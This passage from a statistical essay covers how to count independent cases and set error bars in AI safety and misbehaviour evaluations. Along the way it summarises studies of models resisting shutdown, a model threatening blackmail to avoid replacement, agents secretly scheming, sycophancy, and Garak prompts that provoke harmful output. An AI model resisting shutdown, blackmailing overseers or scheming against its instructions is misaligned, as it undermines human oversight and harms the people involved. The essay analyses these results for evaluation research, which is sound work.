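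On MMLU, by contrast, Messing found that prompt wording contributed only 2.7% of the variance of the mean score, while the questions contributed about 80%. Accuracy under the four prompts ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Romanou and colleagues' finding that about half of the variance was within questions for most open-weight models. Their figure is a share of the variance of single outcomes, while Messing's is a share of the variance of an average over 200 questions, four prompts and many repeated runs. Most within-question variation is specific to one run or to one pairing of a question with a prompt, so it shrinks rapidly in an average. In Messing's safety data, for example, noise between repeated calls was large for single items but made up less than 0.5% of the variance of the mean.

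Averaging probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If half of the variance in single outcomes came from differences between questions and half from interactions between questions and prompts, the interactions would still make up a fifth of the variance after averaging over four prompts. Messing's prompts all had to keep the same answer format, so they were also milder than the typos and padding that Romanou and colleagues used. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off. Messing excluded it, but counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share from 2.7% to 70%, so the result depends heavily on whether a prompt that breaks the scoring counts as a legitimate variant.

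The 2.7% also applies only to a test with four prompts and 200 questions. If it came entirely from average effects, using one prompt would make the prompts' contribution four times as large, and using 2,000 questions would cut the questions' contribution to a tenth. The prompts would then contribute more than the questions. A tester who finds a low prompt share in a small pilot test may therefore still need more than one template for a much larger suite.

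Tests of agents also share a *harness*, the software that supplies the system prompt, the tools and the loop in which the agent works. Messing treats harnesses as prompt variants and reanalysed 22,198 attempts at the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, by 17 models under six harnesses. The benchmark's published intervals, which cover only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. When variation between tasks and harnesses was included, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The effect of a harness on a particular model, beyond its average effect on all models, had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. As with the formats that Sclar and colleagues tested, running every model in the same harness would not remove this model-specific error.

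Messing's safety application used 141 items from AILuminate, a benchmark of whether responses cross safety lines. Each item was a fixed pair of a user's prompt and a model's response, and Messing varied only the instructions to the judges. The wording of those instructions had an average effect of almost zero, but this isn't evidence about rewording scenarios, because the model being tested never received a reworded prompt.

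The choice of judge contributed much more, at 43.8% of the variance of the mean. A judge that scores every response in a suite acts like a shared template, because a lenient judge lowers the misbehaviour rate in every scenario. In this application and another on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that allowed for such shared sources of error. For conclusions meant to hold beyond the judges and prompts used, 100 items therefore gave only about as much precision as 9 to 22 independent ones.

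## Evidence from safety tests and misbehaviour scenarios

Results on benchmark questions suggest that the 1,000 prompts in the running example are equivalent to roughly 20 to 40 independent cases. Most of those questions are short, and each has a right answer. A misbehaviour scenario may include a system prompt, a mailbox and a set of tools, and its outcome depends on what the model does over many steps. Results on variants of a scenario could be more or less correlated than results on variants of a benchmark question, and few researchers have measured this correlation.

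### Reasons to expect a different correlation

ρ should be higher for longer scenarios. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios built to test whether agents secretly pursue goals that conflict with their instructions. Each scenario gives the agent a role, an ordinary task, tools and a set of files, such as source code and logs. Rewording the task leaves the files and tools unchanged, so most of what the model reads is the same in every variant, whereas paraphrasing a one-sentence question may change nearly every word.

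The rarity of misbehaviour should lower ρ. Imagine that every run puts some amount of pressure on the model, and that the model misbehaves when the pressure passes a fixed threshold. The pressure follows a bell curve, with half of its variance coming from the scenario and half from wording and chance. Raising the threshold makes misbehaviour rarer, and it also lowers ρ:

| Misbehaviour rate | ρ | Effective cases in 1,000 prompts | Standard error |
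|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 58 | 6.6 points |
| 10% | 0.25 | 76 | 3.4 points |
| 5% | 0.20 | 91 | 2.3 points |
| 1% | 0.12 | 145 | 0.8 points |

Failures become harder to predict from the scenario because most now require both a risky scenario and an unlucky wording or chance event. The effective number of cases rises, but at a failure rate of 1% the standard error is almost as large as the rate. But real failures may not follow bell curves. If a model misbehaves whenever it finds a certain kind of email and never otherwise, ρ is 1 no matter how rare those emails are.

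Long tasks could raise or lower ρ. An agent that takes 20 steps, with a 0.5% chance of going wrong at each, will misbehave in about 10% of runs. If that chance is the same in every scenario, the failures are scattered and ρ is zero. But a long task could also raise ρ by leading different runs to the same point, for instance if the agent always ends up opening the email about its replacement.

Without an answer key, scoring adds noise. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had four language models score the same responses for sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of honesty. About a third of the variance in single scores came from the judging rather than the responses. This noise lowers ρ because it makes the model's behaviour look less consistent across variants of a scenario than it was. The amount of noise depends on the judge. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score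 the same 50 transcripts five times each, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its scores, but GPT-5 often did.

A fixed cut-off can turn a small change in score into a change of outcome. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models, in two different wordings, how far they would support a piece of online content. On a five-point scale, 71% of scores for tweets and 80% for news items differed by at most one point. These figures are weaker evidence of consistency than they may appear, because two scores drawn at random from the five would be that close 52% of the time, and more often if scores cluster around the middle. If only a 4 or 5 counted as support, a one-point change could also flip the outcome. The second wording reversed the scale as well, so the differences are not purely an effect of paraphrasing.

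### Correlations in tests of conduct

No published study appears to report ρ across paraphrases of misbehaviour scenarios. Kaur notes that developers who disclose results from red-team tests, which try to provoke harmful behaviour, almost never report a correlation or an effective sample size. The closest figures come from studies that grouped their results in other ways.

Keough collected 8,830 responses from eight versions of Google's Gemini to 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy, about 25 responses per prompt. Each version was tested with no special instructions, with a direct instruction to put truth ahead of agreement, and with a longer reasoning procedure. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, which gives a design effect of 5.15, so the 8,830 responses are equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. The published confidence intervals treat all responses as independent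 and are therefore roughly 2.3 times too narrow.

In this audit, a cluster is one prompt given to different models under different instructions, not a set of paraphrases, so the ρ of 0.171 could be too low or too high for paraphrases. Differences between models and instructions make the responses in a cluster less alike. For example, the direct instruction lowered the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. Giving one model 25 paraphrases under one set of instructions would remove these differences, which would tend to raise ρ. But the wording in each cluster was identical, and varying it would tend to lower ρ.

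The figure of 1,716 also applies only to an average over all the models and instructions. Under one set of instructions, a single model answered just 350 prompts, most of them once. Comparing models on the same prompts largely cancels out differences in how tempting the prompts are. Keough's paired test on the 350 prompts still found a clear difference among the three generations of Gemini.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* studies models that misbehave broadly after training on narrow bad data, such as insecure code. One part of the study has 5,200 scored responses to only eight distinct questions, and another has 2,100 responses to 83 questions. The study averages all the responses to a question and its paraphrases before comparing questions. According to the paper, counting every response in the first part as independent would inflate the effective sample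 size more than a hundredfold.

The warning holds over a wide range of correlations. With 650 responses per question, the design effect exceeds 100 whenever the correlation within questions (ρ) is above about 0.15. But most of the 5,200 responses appear to be repeated runs of the original questions by different trained versions of the model, so they are weak evidence about paraphrases. The study doesn't assume that ρ is 1, since calculating the standard error from the question averages gives the right precision for any ρ. Those averages vary less when the responses within a question are less alike. If ρ were 0.3, the eight questions would be worth about 27 independent cases. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies misalignment caused by examples in a prompt, also allows for clustering by question and repeats its main test with four templates.

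The choice of questions can matter more than the number of responses. Betley and colleagues, who first described this kind of misalignment in 2025, found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

### Moral and personality questions

Psychological tests of language models often ask questions about conduct or character that have no right answer. Lin (2027) reviews this work in *From Prompts to Constructs* and finds many strong effects of wording. In one set of moral dilemmas, relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's preferences. In some conditions, small changes to the prompt altered answers more than 70% of the time.

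A flip rate of 70% can't be typical of a large set of paraphrases. With two possible answers and 50 variants, at most about 51% of pairs can disagree, which happens when the answers split evenly. A higher figure must come from particular formats that shift the model's answers in opposite directions. Using one of those formats for every dilemma would produce the kind of shared error that a single template causes, and would not show that the wordings of each dilemma are independent.

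Models may also agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". If a model tends to agree with whatever statement it is given, its answers will look consistent across paraphrases of the same statement. Testing the opposite statement as well would reveal this tendency.

Other results show more stability. Lin cites work by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's personality scores varied less across thousands of prompt variations than scores vary between people. Lin suggests that the model may have been repeating associations with familiar questionnaires from its training data. If so, newly written misbehaviour scenarios would show less of this stability.

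Psychologists call agreement between alternative wordings of a test *parallel-forms reliability*. Applied to single scenarios, it is much the same quantity as ρ. A psychologist would welcome a value of 0.9 because it means that wording hardly affects the score, but it also means that 50 paraphrases of a scenario count as only 1.1 independent cases.

### Rewording in tests of shutdown and scheming

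The clearest experiments on wording in misbehaviour tests concern shutdown. In a test designed by the organisation Palisade Research, an agent works through mathematics problems and learns partway that it will be shut down when it asks for the next one. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish the problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* recreated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately. Each version of the instructions had 1,000 runs:

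| What the user's message added | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A warning that shutdown might come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| A statement that this took priority over everything else, and that the model should keep asking for problems | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. Google DeepMind concluded that the original resistance came from conflicting instructions, and that this test gives little evidence of a drive for self-preservation.

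*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a later study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave the test to thirteen models. One of them, Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 72% of runs even after a message told it to comply. It resisted in 67% when the message told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, and in 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". The last two messages call for the same action in this test, because the task is what conflicts with shutdown, but they are not strict paraphrases because they differ in emphasis and scope.

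These experiments show that a few sentences in a long task can have a large effect, so a long scenario does not guarantee a high ρ. But each experiment has only one basic scenario, and calculating ρ requires variation between scenarios. Thorstad similarly warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task.

Research on scheming has mostly varied the content of the scenarios. Ruan and colleagues compared versions with and without a long-term goal, pressure to pursue it, hints about how to do so, and monitoring. Adding a long-term goal sharply increased scheming in all five agents they tested. Monitoring only the agents' actions sometimes increased scheming. These changes give the model a different aim or different reasons to act, so the results are not evidence about paraphrases.

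The selection of scenarios would also affect any ρ calculated from this benchmark. Ruan and colleagues ran each candidate scenario with four models and kept it only if at least one schemed. This filter removes many scenarios in which no model schemed, which usually lowers ρ, so a value from the selected suite would not apply to ordinary tasks.

Evidence on blackmail is more limited. Thorstad recounts the best-known case, in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model then threatened to reveal the affair. Gupta and colleagues say the study behind this case used a small number of simulated corporate scenarios, so a similar warning applies.

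### New scenarios or altered copies

Paraphrasing saves much less effort when tools can generate scenarios, because a language model can write new situations as well as reword existing ones. Anthropic's Petri explores many kinds of behaviour in scenarios that its user specifies, while Bloom, also from Anthropic, concentrates on one behaviour. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios to Petri.

Bloom's diversity setting determines the mix of new scenarios and altered copies. At the 0.2 setting, a suite of 50 evaluations contains ten scenarios with five versions of each. If ρ were 0.5, that suite would count as about 17 independent cases. Fifty separate scenarios would count as up to 50, with the same number of conversations with the model under test.

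To compare repeated runs with altered versions, Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, and separately ran five altered versions of each of ten scenarios. In both cases, scores varied little within scenarios whose average score was very high or very low, and much more within those whose average was in the middle. They describe these middle scenarios as sensitive to small differences and able to "tip either way".

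This pattern would appear for almost any model, because scores on a limited scale can't vary much when their average is close to either end. To find ρ, we would need to know how many scenarios fall at the ends and how many fall in the middle. Gupta and colleagues report that some scenarios consistently produced the behaviour and others consistently did not, which suggests that ρ is above zero, but they do not give a value for it.

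The repeated runs in this comparison resemble paraphrases. In its normal mode, Bloom writes a new system prompt and opening message from the scenario description for each conversation, then adapts to the model's replies. Five repetitions of a scenario are therefore usually five variants of it. Bloom can also keep the wording fixed in single-exchange tests, but Gupta and colleagues advise against relying on its automatic generation for tests that must change exactly one word.

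A later version of the tool, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, lets users choose what to vary. Its documentation gives an example with five base scenarios and two variations of each, for 15 versions in total. One variation, called "noise", is close to a paraphrase because it changes something minor, such as the user's name or the name of a tool. The other changes the stakes by adding emotional pressure, such as desperation or a deadline. The software averages repeated runs of a version into one score by default, but it treats each of the 15 versions as a separate sample. An ordinary standard error over those samples would therefore treat all 15 as independent, even the near-paraphrases.

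New scenarios may not be independent either. Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom a single blackmail transcript as the example for their self-preservation tests, which had 100 evaluations in each suite. They also found that the model running the conversations could change the results substantially. When they tested a model instructed to become steadily more cheerful, its score differed from the normal model's by about six points when some models ran the conversations, but by only one point when GPT-5 did. Using the same example or the same model to run the conversations can affect a whole suite in the same way as a shared template.

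Keough's 350 prompts were written in a similar way. Keough gave Claude Opus 4.5 ten sample prompts for each of seven categories and had it write the rest. The correlation of 0.171 measures only how similar responses to the same prompt are, so we can't tell from it whether prompts based on the same samples also produce similar results. Ruan and colleagues did more to keep their scenarios different, using three models to write them and choosing from 935 combinations of tool categories.

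### Whether a changed outcome means a changed scenario

The shutdown results support an objection to the whole idea of measuring ρ across paraphrases. If rewording changes what a model does, the argument goes, then the rewording must have changed the scenario. The argument has three premises:

1. Two prompts are variants of one scenario only if they describe the same situation.
2. In a test of conduct, the situation includes the stakes, what the agent may do and how real everything seems.
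3. A model changes its conduct only when something about the situation has changed.

If all three are true, genuine paraphrases never get different outcomes, and any version that does is a new scenario.

The first two premises are sound, and they explain much of the shutdown data. Google DeepMind's messages specified which instruction took priority, so they changed what the model had permission to do. Compliance rates for the first three versions of the message were 7%, 84% and 100%. The differences between these rates account for 71% of the variance in outcomes, and chance accounts for the rest. That 71% is wording variance if the messages are paraphrases and variance between scenarios if they are three scenarios, so the same results could support either a low ρ or a high one.

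Commenters on Google DeepMind's post disagreed about how to interpret the results. One argued that the model had recognised that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goal, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. Another replied that wanting to complete the assigned task was enough to explain its behaviour. Under either interpretation, we cannot use a rate measured with the explicit instructions to predict how the model behaves without them, so test designers should treat the two versions as different scenarios.

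The third premise is false. When the user's message only warned of a possible shutdown, Gemini complied in 84% of runs, so two runs of that same prompt would have different outcomes about 27% of the time. The relabelled moral dilemmas are another counterexample, because the choice is the same whether the options are labelled "(A)" or "Case 1". A change of outcome may be a reason to recheck a paraphrase, but it can't show that the meaning has changed.

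Using unchanged behaviour as the test of equivalence would also make the answer circular. Suppose five of the 20 scenarios in the running example are risky, and the model misbehaves in 20 of the 50 paraphrases of each. A tester who insists that paraphrases of one scenario must have the same outcome would split each risky scenario into one that always fails and one that never does. Outcomes would not vary within any of the resulting 25 scenarios, so ρ would be 1 by definition. The tester would conclude that paraphrases add no information, whatever the model had done. The misbehaviour rate could also change, from 10% of prompts to 20% of scenarios.

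Testers need another way to check equivalence. For the reasoning problems of Srikanth and colleagues, a paraphrase was acceptable if the correct answer stayed the same. There is usually no correct answer for conduct, but there are correct answers to questions about the situation. For an agent facing replacement, a tester could ask:

- Who wants to replace the agent, and when?
- May the agent copy files or contact other people?
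- Which instruction comes first if two conflict?
- What will happen if the agent does nothing?

People who have not seen the test results could answer these questions for every paraphrase. If their answers match, the facts, stakes and permissions are probably the same. A language model could do the first pass, as long as people check a sample. The tester should settle the questions and the rule for rejecting paraphrases before running the tests, and apply them to every paraphrase. Checking only the paraphrases that changed the outcome would remove real wording effects along with faulty paraphrases, and make the estimate of ρ too high.

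Realism is harder to check because it depends on impressions as well as stated facts. Ruan and colleagues had a language model rate how feasible and plausible their scenarios were from 1 to 4, and had people rate a smaller sample. A tester could rate each paraphrase in a similar way. Petri Bloom also scores realism, but its judge reads the whole conversation, including what the tested model did. The judge might find a scenario less realistic because the model misbehaved, and the check for equivalence would then depend partly on the outcome.

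The model's own reasoning can help, but it needs careful interpretation for the same reason. In runs where Gemini did not comply with the shutdown, its reasoning raised the possibility that the message was part of a puzzle 33% of the time with the original instructions and 89% of the time with the warning. But the warning also reduced non-compliant runs from 93% to 16% of the total. As a share of all runs, those in which Gemini both failed to comply and raised this possibility fell from about 31% to 14%. Without the same figures for compliant runs, we cannot tell whether the warning changed how real the test seemed.

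Some paraphrases will remain hard to classify because, as Lin points out, a model may infer unstated background facts from a cue in the prompt. For example, a more formal wording might lead the model to assume that it works for a large company with strict monitoring, even if no reader would draw that conclusion. If people would reasonably make the same inference, the paraphrase has changed the scenario. Otherwise, the model's response is an effect of wording, and the paraphrase belongs in the calculation of ρ.

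## Counting the cases in a suite

A tester can count the cases in a suite in four ways, each based on an assumption about ρ, the correlation between variants of one scenario.

| What the tester counts | Assumption about ρ | Count in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0 | 1,000 |
| Scenarios | 1 | 20 |
| Clusters of similar text | 1 within a cluster | about 20, if each scenario's paraphrases form one cluster |
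| Effective cases | whatever value the outcomes suggest | 58, if ρ is one third |

The first two counts can be calculated without test results. The last depends on an estimate of ρ, which may be poor when there are few scenarios.

### Clustered standard errors

A tester can often get the right standard error without estimating ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, a technique from the social sciences, for tests whose questions come in related groups. If sᵢ is the score on item i, s̄ is the average score and N is the number of items,

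SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. A pair adds to the sum if both scores are above average or both are below, and subtracts if they are on opposite sides. If the variants of a scenario tend to fail together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows, but if their outcomes are unrelated, the pairs roughly cancel out and the standard error barely changes.

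When all S scenarios have the same number of variants, the formula needs only each scenario's own failure rate, pₛ, and the overall rate, p:

SE(clustered)² = (1/S²) × Σ (pₛ − p)²

Suppose the 100 failures in the running example fall in five scenarios, with 20 in each. Those five scenarios have a failure rate of 40%, which is 30 points above the average, and the other fifteen have a rate of zero, which is 10 points below it. The squared differences add up to 0.6. Dividing by the square of the number of scenarios, 20², gives 0.0015. The standard error is the square root of that, or 3.9 points, compared with 0.9 points for 1,000 independent tests.

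Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a benchmark with several questions about each passage of text. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. With ten versions of each question, that increase implies a ρ of about 0.28. Translation is a form of rewording, but a model may be weaker in some languages than in others, so paraphrases in a single language would probably have a higher ρ.

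The formula works well only with many clusters. If a quarter of all scenarios of this kind are risky, about 9% of suites with 20 scenarios will contain two risky ones or fewer. A suite with two has a misbehaviour rate of about 4% and a clustered standard error of 2.7 points, so its 95% interval ends just above 9%, below the true rate of 10%. Suites whose rate is too low also have a standard error that is too small. Overall, the interval contains the true rate only about 90% of the time, and most of its errors make the model look safer than it is. If the model never misbehaves, every scenario has a rate of zero, so the standard error is also zero.

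### A model for few clusters

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with between 3 and 100 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the usual intervals depend.) When the questions came in clusters, both ordinary and clustered standard errors gave intervals that missed the true rate too often. The only method with the right coverage at every size was a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, which has separate levels for the overall rate and for each cluster:

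1. The overall rate, θ, can be anything from 0 to 1, and all values are equally plausible at the start.
2. Each scenario has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ. A second unknown, d, sets how close these rates are to θ. It determines the correlation, since ρ = 1/(1 + d).
3. Each variant fails with its scenario's probability, independently of the others.

The number of failures in a scenario then follows a *beta-binomial distribution*. To fit the model, a computer draws thousands of pairs of θ and d and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed failures. The interval comes from the weighted values of θ. When the data leave ρ uncertain, pairs with very different values of ρ can all receive substantial weight, which makes the interval wider.

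Bowyer and colleagues simulated the data from the same model they fitted to them, so good coverage was to be expected. But when they generated data from other distributions of θ, their Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones.

Methods that rely on a few clusters show the same weakness on real results. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, which has many versions of each school mathematics problem. The correlation between versions of a problem was 0.74 for the model tested. Drawing 100 questions from 10 base problems, rather than from 100, raised the standard deviation of the score from 2.7 to 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval then contained the target only 51% of the time. A bootstrap that resampled whole base problems, an approach similar to clustered standard errors, raised this to 85%. On a programming benchmark,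 the interval from the same kind of bootstrap contained the target 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two software repositories and 0% when they came from one, because a single cluster contains no information about differences between clusters.

Qiu did better by estimating ρ from separate data and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, which gave 93% coverage for the ten base problems. The Bayesian model uses no separate data and instead accounts for the uncertainty that remains because the suite contains little information about ρ.

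### Clusters of similar text

Someone who receives a suite without labels may not know which prompts are variants of one scenario. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) groups prompts by their text. An embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, and similar texts get similar lists. The method tries many numbers of clusters, groups the most similar prompts each time, and assigns one success rate to each cluster. It gives more weight to groupings that better explain the tested model's results.

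Tests of the method used four sets of prompts from Garak, a tool that scans language models for security weaknesses. Each set had 36 to 64 prompts that try to make a model do something harmful or unintended, such as print control codes that can disrupt other software. Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, both very small models by current standards, answered every prompt 25 times each. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The clustered model also had 4% to 73% smaller errors when predicting results on held-out prompts.

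These factors depend on cluster size. Counting prompts instead of clusters can overstate the total by a factor of at most the average number of prompts per cluster, so the factor could be much larger in a suite with 50 paraphrases per scenario.

The method assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate, so it ignores any effect of wording within a cluster. The rewording studies covered earlier contradict this assumption, since many models succeed on some wordings of a question and fail on others. The method can partly compensate by using more clusters when a few fit the results poorly. But it still groups prompts by textual similarity, and a wording that triggers misbehaviour may look much like one that doesn't.

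Similar text also does not guarantee similar behaviour. In Google DeepMind's shutdown test, adding a few sentences to the prompt raised compliance from 7% to 100%. An embedding model might well put both versions in one cluster. It might also separate two paraphrases that share few words, even if the tested model treats them alike. Llewellyn and colleagues found that their clusters performed about as well as hand-labelled ones. That supports using the clusters to group prompts by meaning, but people who label prompts do not observe correlations in a model's behaviour either.

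Giving each cluster equal weight can also change the result. On the control-code attacks, the average over all prompts was 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. Weighting the embedding-based clusters equally gave averages of 26% and 24%. Doing the same with the hand-labelled clusters gave 20% and 23%, which reversed the ranking of the models. A tester has to decide whether a cluster with many prompts should count for more than one with few.

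For Mamba on these attacks, the ordinary interval was 22% to 40%. The embedding-based interval was narrower, at 24% to 28%, even though the method had found fewer independent samples. This is because the method averages the rates of the clusters in the suite and does not treat them as a sample from a larger population. The interval therefore applies only to these clusters, and a claim about attacks of this kind in general would need a wider one.

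Llewellyn and colleagues suggest extending the method to let success rates vary within a cluster, which would answer the objection about wording variance. They also suggest treating cluster membership as uncertain. Neither change would make text a reliable guide to behaviour, so a tester who knows which scenario each prompt came from should use the scenario labels.

### When the model never misbehaves

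Suppose the model misbehaves in none of the 1,000 runs. The usual 95% upper bound is the highest true rate of misbehavior that would still produce no misbehavior 5% of the time. For n independent tests, this bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.3% if all 1,000 prompts are independent and 13.9% if only the 20 scenarios are independent.

To see what happens in between, suppose the true rate p is 1% and ρ is 0.5. In the beta-binomial model, the chance that all m variants of one scenario pass is the product, for i from 0 to m − 1, of

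(b + i)/(a + b + i)

where a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. Here a is 0.01 and b is 0.99, so a scenario with 50 variants has a 95.6% chance of showing no failures. The chance for all 20 scenarios is 0.956 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 41%. If the prompts were independent, it would be under 0.01%. A tester might try to account for clustering by using 39, the effective number of cases at this ρ, in the formula for independent tests. The answer would then be 0.99³⁹, or about 67%.

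| ρ | Chance of no failures at a true rate of 1%: beta-binomial | The same, from the effective number | Upper bound after no failures: beta-binomial | The same, from the effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 18% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 53% | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 67% | 3.3% | 7.4% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 75% | 5.5% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 13.9% | 13.9% |

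This is why Kaur calls using an effective number in such formulas a first-order heuristic and prefers the beta-binomial model. The effective number gives the right variance for the rate, but models with the same variance can give different chances of seeing no failures. In the example, the beta-binomial model implies that about 3% of scenarios have failure rates between 2% and 50%. These scenarios contribute relatively little to ρ, but fifty paraphrases of one of them will probably produce at least one failure.

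The beta-binomial model is also an assumption. If the model being tested misbehaves about half the time in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, the overall rate is still 1% and ρ is still about 0.5. But the chance of a clean suite is now 67%, the same as the effective number gives. The rate and ρ together therefore don't determine the chance of a clean suite. At a ρ of 0.5, the upper bound could reasonably be 3.3% or 7.5%, depending on how failure rates vary between scenarios.

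A tester cannot estimate ρ from a clean suite either, so they have to get a value from elsewhere or allow for a range. With the starting assumptions that Bowyer and colleagues use for θ and d, their model gives an upper bound of about 8% for 20 clean scenarios with 50 variants each. This bound depends heavily on those assumptions because the data cannot rule out a high ρ.

Kaur calculates that 299 independent tests are enough to keep the chance of a clean result below 5% when the true rate is 1%. In the beta-binomial model with ρ at 0.5, a tester could reach the same standard with 299 scenarios in one wording each (299 runs), 131 scenarios in five wordings each (655 runs), or 67 scenarios in fifty wordings each (3,350 runs). Paraphrases can thus replace some scenarios, but the number of extra runs needed per scenario replaced rises rapidly.

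### What the Claude 2 figure counted

Readers also need to know what counts as a case in a reported result. Gizmodo reported in 2023 that Claude 2 had given a harmful response in four of more than 300 cases. Those cases were the 328 prompts in the test described earlier, so the rate per prompt is 1.2%, and Kaur gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Kaur points out that users receive responses, so a claim about deployment needs the share of responses that were harmful. Anthropic's model card does not give that share. One of the four prompts produced harmful responses about half the time, or in two or three of the five samples. The other three could have produced between one and five each, so the total is between 5 and 18 out of 1,640, or between 0.3% and 1.1%.

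Even an exact total would not justify an interval based on 1,640 independent cases. The prompt that failed about half the time shows that responses to the same prompt are correlated. Kaur notes that Anthropic could easily have resolved the ambiguity by stating the unit of analysis and either ρ or the effective number of cases.

### Estimating ρ from a pilot

A pilot for the running example could use all 20 scenarios, with five wordings of each and two runs of each wording, for a total of 200 runs. From these, the tester can estimate the misbehaviour rate, how often two runs of one wording have different outcomes, and how often two wordings of one scenario do. With the earlier values (10%, 8% and 12%), sampling noise is 0.04, wording variance is 0.02 and the variance between scenarios is 0.03, so ρ is one third.

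This estimate is very rough. If outcomes followed a bell curve, the standard error of ρ from S scenarios with m variants each would be approximately

(1 − ρ) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] × √(2/[m(m − 1)(S − 1)])

With 20 scenarios and five wordings of each, the standard error is 0.11, so the 95% range for ρ runs from about 0.1 to 0.55. The full suite of 1,000 prompts could therefore be equivalent to about 35 to 155 independent cases. Using fifty wordings per scenario would lower the standard error only to 0.08. A pilot with 40 scenarios and five wordings of each would give about the same standard error with a fifth of the prompts.

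Yes-or-no outcomes make the estimate less certain, especially when failures are rare. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance*, a maternal health study, notes that estimates of ρ for rare outcomes such as maternal death are unlikely to be reliable. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* recommends using ρ to plan trials with yes-or-no outcomes unless the proportion is very small.

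The simulations in *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?* (2016) showed that pilot studies in medicine are usually too small to estimate ρ precisely, and that the sample sizes planned from them tend to be too low. According to *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, a pilot with ten clusters of about 50 people might show only that a proportion lies between 30% and 70%.

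Qiu's results on GSM-Symbolic are more encouraging. In pilots with six source questions, the predicted increase in standard deviation was off by between −38% and +20%. With 15 to 24 source questions, the errors stayed between about −12% and +16%, so Qiu recommends at least 15 sources. Both right and wrong answers were common in that test, so a pilot for rare misbehaviour would need more sources.

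The effect of wording shared by all scenarios, such as a system prompt, is harder to estimate in a pilot. The 20 scenarios above have 100 separate wordings, which give a fair estimate of the typical wording variance. But a pilot that compares five system prompts has only five examples from which to estimate how much system prompts differ. In simulated ratings from *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, four versions of a prompt gave a variance estimate of 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which studies how often models recommend particular brands, used five versions of one question to estimate how many repeated runs a reliable audit needs. The best estimate was 56 runs, but the interval stretched from 19 to infinity.

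A pilot can also take more model calls than the test it is meant to improve. Qiu's pilot took 2,560 calls, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation, so it would be worthwhile only if the tester used the result several times. Earlier test results can serve as a pilot without new calls, but ρ depends on the model. Across 129 systems on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between tasks from one repository mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073.

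### Where to spend the next call

If calls to the model are the only cost, the next call should go to a new scenario, which reduces every source of variance. But suppose creating a scenario costs k times as much as writing, checking and running one wording. The number of wordings per scenario that gives the most precision for the money is

m = √[k × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a scenario costs 50 times as much as a wording (k = 50) and ρ is one third, the best number of wordings per scenario is ten. For the cost of 20 scenarios with 50 wordings each, the tester could have 33 scenarios with ten each. Those 330 prompts would be equivalent to about 83 independent cases, compared with 58 for the original 1,000. Fifty wordings per scenario would be the best choice only if a scenario cost 1,250 times as much as a wording.

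An imprecise estimate of ρ matters less for choosing the number of wordings than for calculating the effective number. The best number of wordings falls from 21 to 6 as ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.55, so the tester should use far fewer than 50 anywhere in that range. Messing similarly found in simulations that testers can reliably identify from a pilot which change to a test would improve precision most.

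Reruns reduce only sampling noise, so they are rarely the best use of a call. In the simulated ratings of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, running one prompt five times raised a reliability score from 0.74 to 0.78, while running four prompts once each raised it to 0.84.

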